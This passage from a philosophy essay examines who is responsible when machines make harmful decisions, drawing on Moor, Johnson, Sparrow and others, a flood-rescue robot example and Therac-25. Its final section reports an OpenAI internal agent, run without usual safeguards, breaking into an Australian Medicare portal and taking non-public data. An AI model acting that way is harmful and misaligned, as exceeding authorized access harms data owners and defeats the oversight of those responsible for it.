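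The comparison between rescue boats and juries is debatable. A conviction condemns someone in the name of the community, whereas people stranded on a roof mostly want to be rescued. Grant and colleagues allow that other considerations can outweigh these duties, and if the robot saved many more people than the officials did, most residents would presumably prefer the robot. The agency could also keep an official in charge and have the robot advise her, but the residents would get her consideration as well as the robot's advice only if she read the log herself before deciding, rather than approving whatever the robot recommended.

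## Who is responsible when the machine cannot be blamed?

Suppose the official approved the robot's recommendation without reading the log, and the boats went to the hospital. The families of the eleven residents who drowned want to know who is responsible. The official says she followed a machine with a better record than hers. The manufacturer says the agency tested the robot and chose to use it, and the agency says nobody there knew the robot would overlook the message about the stairs.

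In 1979, Moor wrote that computers are causally responsible for their decisions but not legally or morally responsible, because the computers he had in mind are not persons. Investigators therefore have a reason to examine a robot, as they would a failed generator, but not to blame it.

Moor later considered how anyone would praise or punish a robot. Robots might learn through something like praise and punishment, but he preferred a more direct answer. A robot that isn't a full ethical agent would have no rights, so people could simply repair it or, as he added in his 2009 article, reprogram it. Repair needs a different justification from punishment. An agency may punish an official only if she did something to deserve it, and no more than she deserves. Engineers need only a good reason to think the robot will do better afterwards, so they may rewrite all its priorities over one small mistake,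 or change a robot that made no mistake.

Moor discussed fixing robots that malfunction, but a robot can also make a terrible decision while working exactly as intended. If the decision came from a rule to go to the building with the most people, an engineer won't find a broken part and will have to ask who wrote the rule and who accepted it.

Moor concluded that because computers are not responsible for their decisions, responsibility stays with people, who have a continuing duty to ask how a computer's competence has been demonstrated and why, given our basic goals and values, it is better to use a computer than a person in that situation. An agency that tested its robot on river floods should ask these questions again before using it in a coastal storm or after installing new software. Moor worried that economic pressure would stop people from asking. A robot may cost less than a night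 shift of trained officials, and if it performs well for a few years, there may be no trained officials left to compare it with.

If a machine isn't morally responsible for a decision, it doesn't follow that some human is. Lightning isn't morally responsible for the fires it starts, and that doesn't make any human responsible for them. But people delegate decisions to machines, which they don't do with lightning. When they delegate a decision, they choose who or what will make it, on what evidence, and whether they can take it back.

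### Competence and authority

A good record is a reason to give a person or a robot the authority to decide, but it doesn't confer that authority. When Weizenbaum objected that computers are outsiders to human affairs, Moor replied that an informed outsider can be competent, although there may be good reasons not to give her power. A retired rescue coordinator may know better than anyone where the boats should go, but nobody appointed her, and the residents would have no way to remove her if she chose badly.

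Moor considered three general rules for deciding when to let computers decide. He found all three plausible and rejected all three:

- *Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make.* It would be a pointless intrusion for a computer to decide which shoe you put on first. But if a computer's medical decisions saved many more lives than human ones, that would outweigh the pleasure and freedom of deciding for ourselves.
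- *Computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently.* Some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space journeys, is so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept slightly worse decisions and spare people from doing it.
- *Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override.* Suppose computers drive much more safely than people, and accidents soar whenever passengers take over. Then there is a strong moral case for not letting them take over.

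In 1979, Moor concluded that we should judge each use of a computer by whether it promotes our goals and values. A slide usually attributed to an IBM training course from the same year has a stricter rule, that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Moor accepted that computers cannot be held accountable but would have rejected the rule, because he thought that the people who delegate a decision remain responsible for delegating it.

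The rule about overriding matters most for responsibility. A passenger with no controls isn't to blame when the car hits someone, but whoever decided to remove the controls should be able to show why that was safer. Moor stipulates in the example that overriding causes accidents, but a relief agency would have to find out whether it does. If it removed the override, the agency would also lose one of its main ways of discovering that the robot is going wrong, because officials could no longer redirect the boats.

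Moor thought computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. These values include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth. We judge everything else by them and have no further standard by which to judge them. Since we want computers to work for our ends, we don't want them, for instance, to promote computer welfare at the expense of human welfare. Moor didn't think this ruled out much, because people rarely decide to change their basic values.

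The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that we can't keep values out of computers' decisions in this way, because of what values are like and how closely they are intertwined with those decisions. For example, everyone at the aid robot's agency agrees that human life matters and suffering is bad, but this doesn't settle whether a large group at moderate risk should come before a small group at high risk. Whenever the robot chooses between them, it gives one consideration priority over another. Moor's prohibition covers priorities among basic values as well as the values themselves, so, read strictly, it would forbid the triage he wanted the robot to do.

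One could try to save the prohibition by distinguishing between setting a priority and applying it. An essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI makes a similar distinction between *original* decisions, such as writing the rules of a sport, and *derivative* ones, such as refereeing a match. In its main example, a nurse follows hospital guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, whoever wrote them is responsible, because the nurse's job was to apply them and he did so correctly. The essay argues that computers should make only derivative decisions, and only if a person is willing to take responsibility for what they do.

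This works well for a robot with a short list of published rules. It works less well for a language model, because its priorities come from its training and perhaps nobody chose how it would weigh the hospital against the nursing home. The essay concedes that the line between original and derivative decisions is often blurry, and Johnson's objection is strongest where it is blurry. A weaker version of the prohibition can survive the objection. Even if people can't prevent a machine's decisions from expressing priorities, they can find out what those priorities are and refuse to treat them as final. The agency would then have to examine a sample of the robot's hard choices and decide, as a matter of policy, whether to accept them.

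### Accountable machines or moral entities?

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that some machines can be morally accountable for what they cause without being responsible for it. They defined an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. They counted an agent as a moral agent, and therefore accountable, if it can also cause moral good or harm. They thought responsibility requires more, including the mental states that make praise and blame appropriate. A search-and-rescue dog, for example, can be the source of a good action without being responsible for it. When a program causes harm, people can respond by modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it.

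This would let the inquiry evaluate the robot's conduct before finding a guilty human, which is useful if hundreds of people worked on the robot over ten years. But "accountable" is misleading here, because we usually hold someone accountable by making them give an account of what they did, and Floridi and Sanders don't require this of their agents. They describe something closer to Moor's causal responsibility, with a moral assessment of the effects added.

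Johnson argued in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. On the traditional account she uses, an action starts with mental states that include an "intending to act". These cause the agent to do something that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. Computers have internal states that cause outputs, and these outputs can help or harm people, but computers have no intending to act. Johnson gives the example of John and Jack, who both think Mary is about to do something terrible and have the same beliefs and desires about her. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. The difference is that John formed an intending to act, which Johnson thinks came from his freedom, though she admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious.

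This is the weakest part of her argument. Compatibilists will deny that freedom has to be mysterious or non-deterministic. She also says we cannot know whether a non-deterministic computer would be free in the way humans are. That is a reason for doubt, but it hardly shows that computers can never be moral agents.

Johnson's positive view doesn't depend on any of this. She holds that a computer system, unlike a stone, isn't morally neutral, because someone designed it to respond to certain inputs in certain ways and someone else put it to use. Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. Nobody else was near it, and neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill that child. But their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded when the child stepped on it, so Johnson thinks it is a mistake to regard the mine's behaviour as unconnected to human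 action. In her view, the designer, artifact and user act together, and we should evaluate all three.

Johnson disagrees with Floridi and Sanders about how to describe a machine. They let an observer choose whatever level of detail suits the purpose, including one that shows only the robot. Johnson thinks a description that leaves out the designers and users can't help us decide whether the machine is a moral agent. An engineer tracing a fault may need only a description of the robot. At a public inquiry, however, such a description would make it too easy for the agency to say that the robot did it.

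Johnson says much less about how to divide responsibility. The soldier who laid the mine under orders is surely less to blame than the government that ordered a million of them. Peter Asaro suggests that legal theory may be the best guide to dividing responsibility in systems of people and machines. Courts already divide the cost of an accident among several parties, and in some areas they can make a company pay for harm without finding that anyone there was at fault. This would help the families get compensation, but some will also want to know whether anyone did wrong.

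### Could the deaths be nobody's fault?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts agree that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she helped cause it, could have known what her actions might lead to, and acted freely. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines produce more and more outcomes for which no human meets such conditions. When a machine changes its own behaviour through experience, its makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict everything it will do. Matthias thought it unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control, and concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

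Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that nobody can justly be held responsible for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a human pilot had done this, we would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow argues that the programmers aren't to blame if they warned the army that the system might choose its own targets, and that the commander isn't to blame if his orders didn't determine which target it chose. He argues that the aircraft isn't to blame either, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be justly responsible for such deaths, so he concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

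Many apparent responsibility gaps are cases in which investigators can't easily tell who did what. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, contributing to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and inadequate investigation of earlier accidents. It was hard to blame any one person, because any one of these failings might not have killed anyone without the others. But several people had done their jobs badly and were to blame, even if it was hard to divide the blame among them. Matthias and Sparrow make the stronger claim that even a perfect investigation could find nobody to blame.

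The best reply is that people who release a machine they can't predict usually know they can't predict it. Johnson imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns to do so better. Its designer and user may eventually not know exactly how it works, but she doesn't think this excuses them, because they knowingly took a risk. Similarly, someone who lets a tiger loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite because they should have foreseen that kind of harm.

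So we can ask whether the people who built and used the robot took reasonable precautions. If they didn't test it on raw radio logs, or gave the official only ninety seconds to approve its plan, they are to blame, even if nobody foresaw this particular mistake. If they took every reasonable precaution and people still died, there may be nobody to blame, just as when a patient dies after careful surgery. We don't call that death a responsibility gap, because we think nobody did anything wrong.

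I think this reply defeats the general claim that learning machines put their makers beyond blame, but one difference in Sparrow's example remains. An official who had read the message about the stairs and ignored it would have been to blame. A carefully tested robot might make the same mistake without anyone being to blame, so replacing officials with robots can turn some wrongs into accidents.

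How bad this is depends on how valuable blame is. If the robot halved the number of deaths, few people would return the decisions to officials just so that someone could be blamed for the remaining deaths. But the essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI points out that it can help victims to tell the wrongdoer face to face "you have wronged me", and that public recognition of a wrong can lead people to put it right. An agency can preserve some of these benefits by naming, before the flood, a person who will answer for the robot's decisions.

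Naming someone as responsible is fair only if that person can influence the decisions. One of the Therac-25's operators had learned to ignore its cryptic error messages, because there were so many and most had nothing to do with patient safety. She then missed that the machine was set to overdose a patient. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains didn't dispute the cruiser's mistake, because they thought its Aegis defence system gave its crew better information. An official who has to approve the robot's plans needs time to read the log, and she needs to know that her superiors will support her if she disagrees with the robot.

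### Does a machine that justifies itself become responsible?

Some philosophical accounts of responsibility seem more favourable to machines. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that we are responsible for attitudes that depend on our judgements about reasons, because others can ask us to defend those judgements or give them up. Angela Smith developed this into an account of responsibility as answerability, in which someone is responsible for something if others may, in principle, demand that she justify it. Her best-known example is forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, but the friend may still reasonably ask for an explanation, because what we remember reflects what we care about.

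On this view, responsibility doesn't require free choice, or any choice at all, so a machine's lack of free will wouldn't excuse it. If the machine can justify its decisions better than most officials can, it might seem at least as answerable as they are.

Someone can justify a decision without being answerable for it. A press secretary may defend a minister's decision far better than the minister could, but the minister is bound by the reasons the press secretary gives, and has to change the policy or resign if the defence collapses.

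An official might tell the inquiry that she put the hospital first because its patients couldn't survive a loss of power. If a lawyer then shows her a message that the generator was working, she can give another reason or admit that she was wrong. If she admits it, she owes the families an apology, and people will expect her to decide differently in the next flood. She may also lose her job. The robot can concede the point immediately and fluently, but if the lawyer then asks for the best defence of the original decision, it may produce that just as readily.

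Even if the robot kept a record of its earlier justifications and followed them, its reasons would bind it only in the sense of constraining what it did. Anyone with the right password could delete the record, and the robot's commitments with it. Those commitments would last only as long as the agency wanted, so the families would be relying on the agency rather than the robot. A human official can refuse or resign if her employer orders her to drop a principle.

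The robot also has little to lose. Answerability includes accepting the consequences when a justification fails, and it is hard to say what would count as a consequence for a robot. Retraining changes it without, as far as we know, making it worse off. Companies don't feel anything either, and we hold them answerable, but a company has money that a court can take and officers who can speak for it and change what it does. Someone might one day give a machine similar standing, perhaps with a fund to compensate people it harms. These arrangements, rather than the quality of its arguments, would then make the machine answerable in roughly the way a company is.

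Daniel Tigard thinks we can already hold machines responsible to some extent. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argued that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include new kinds of entity. *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, published the same year, draws on theories that divide responsibility into several parts, so a machine could have some of them without the others. We can attribute a decision to the machine and treat it as a sign of what the machine is like. We can demand an explanation and criticise it. We can also restrict what the machine does until it improves. We do these things when we hold a person responsible, and they make sense for a machine even if resentment doesn't.

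Tigard is right that people can sensibly do all this, and that responsibility doesn't have to be all or nothing. Whether to call this holding the robot responsible is partly a question about words, since Moor would have described much of it as testing and repair. The robot's share of responsibility needn't reduce that of the people at the agency, though there is a risk that they will think it does. Responsibility isn't a fixed quantity. If two officials agree to falsify a report, each can be fully to blame. Asaro also thinks agency is a matter of degree, and that robots may gradually move towards full moral agency as they become more sophisticated, but he warns against treating them as moral agents too soon.

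### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal AI agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

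OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kwon began with an apology. Nobody suggested apologising on the agent's behalf or asking it to testify. The agent's account might have helped the engineers, if it was faithful, but the committee needed someone who could speak for OpenAI and change what the company did.

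Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon's explanation for the delay, which was that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff had also seen it as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He conceded that this was not good enough and said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident. The week before, it had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. Kwon withdrew a justification that had failed and the company changed its conduct, which is roughly what it means to be bound by reasons. The company will have to keep acting this way when a disclosure is more embarrassing than this one.

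Kwon answered for the company without having to show that he had made any of the decisions himself. There is no responsibility gap for the delay, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach and decided when and how to report it. Responsibility for the breach itself is less clear, because Kwon called it accidental and nobody seems to have told the agent to break in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a programmer who released one of the first computer worms as an experiment and lost control of it when it copied itself much faster than he expected. People had so little experience of worms then that it was debatable whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept the same excuse today. OpenAI might likewise argue that an agent breaking into a government website was new. That defence is weaker for an agent running without the usual safeguards, and it will be weaker still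 if another agent does the same thing.

On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider reforming the criminal law, and the review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit this offence if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The prime minister did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. By December the government was planning to introduce AI safety legislation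 in 2027.

The proposed offence is close to Johnson's reply to the gap argument. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable precautions, but not that anyone predicted what the model would do or that the model was guilty of anything. A company that took reasonable precautions would not commit the offence, however much harm its model caused. Under the government's plans, though, it could still face penalties if it didn't report a cybersecurity incident quickly or refused to let independent assessors check its models.
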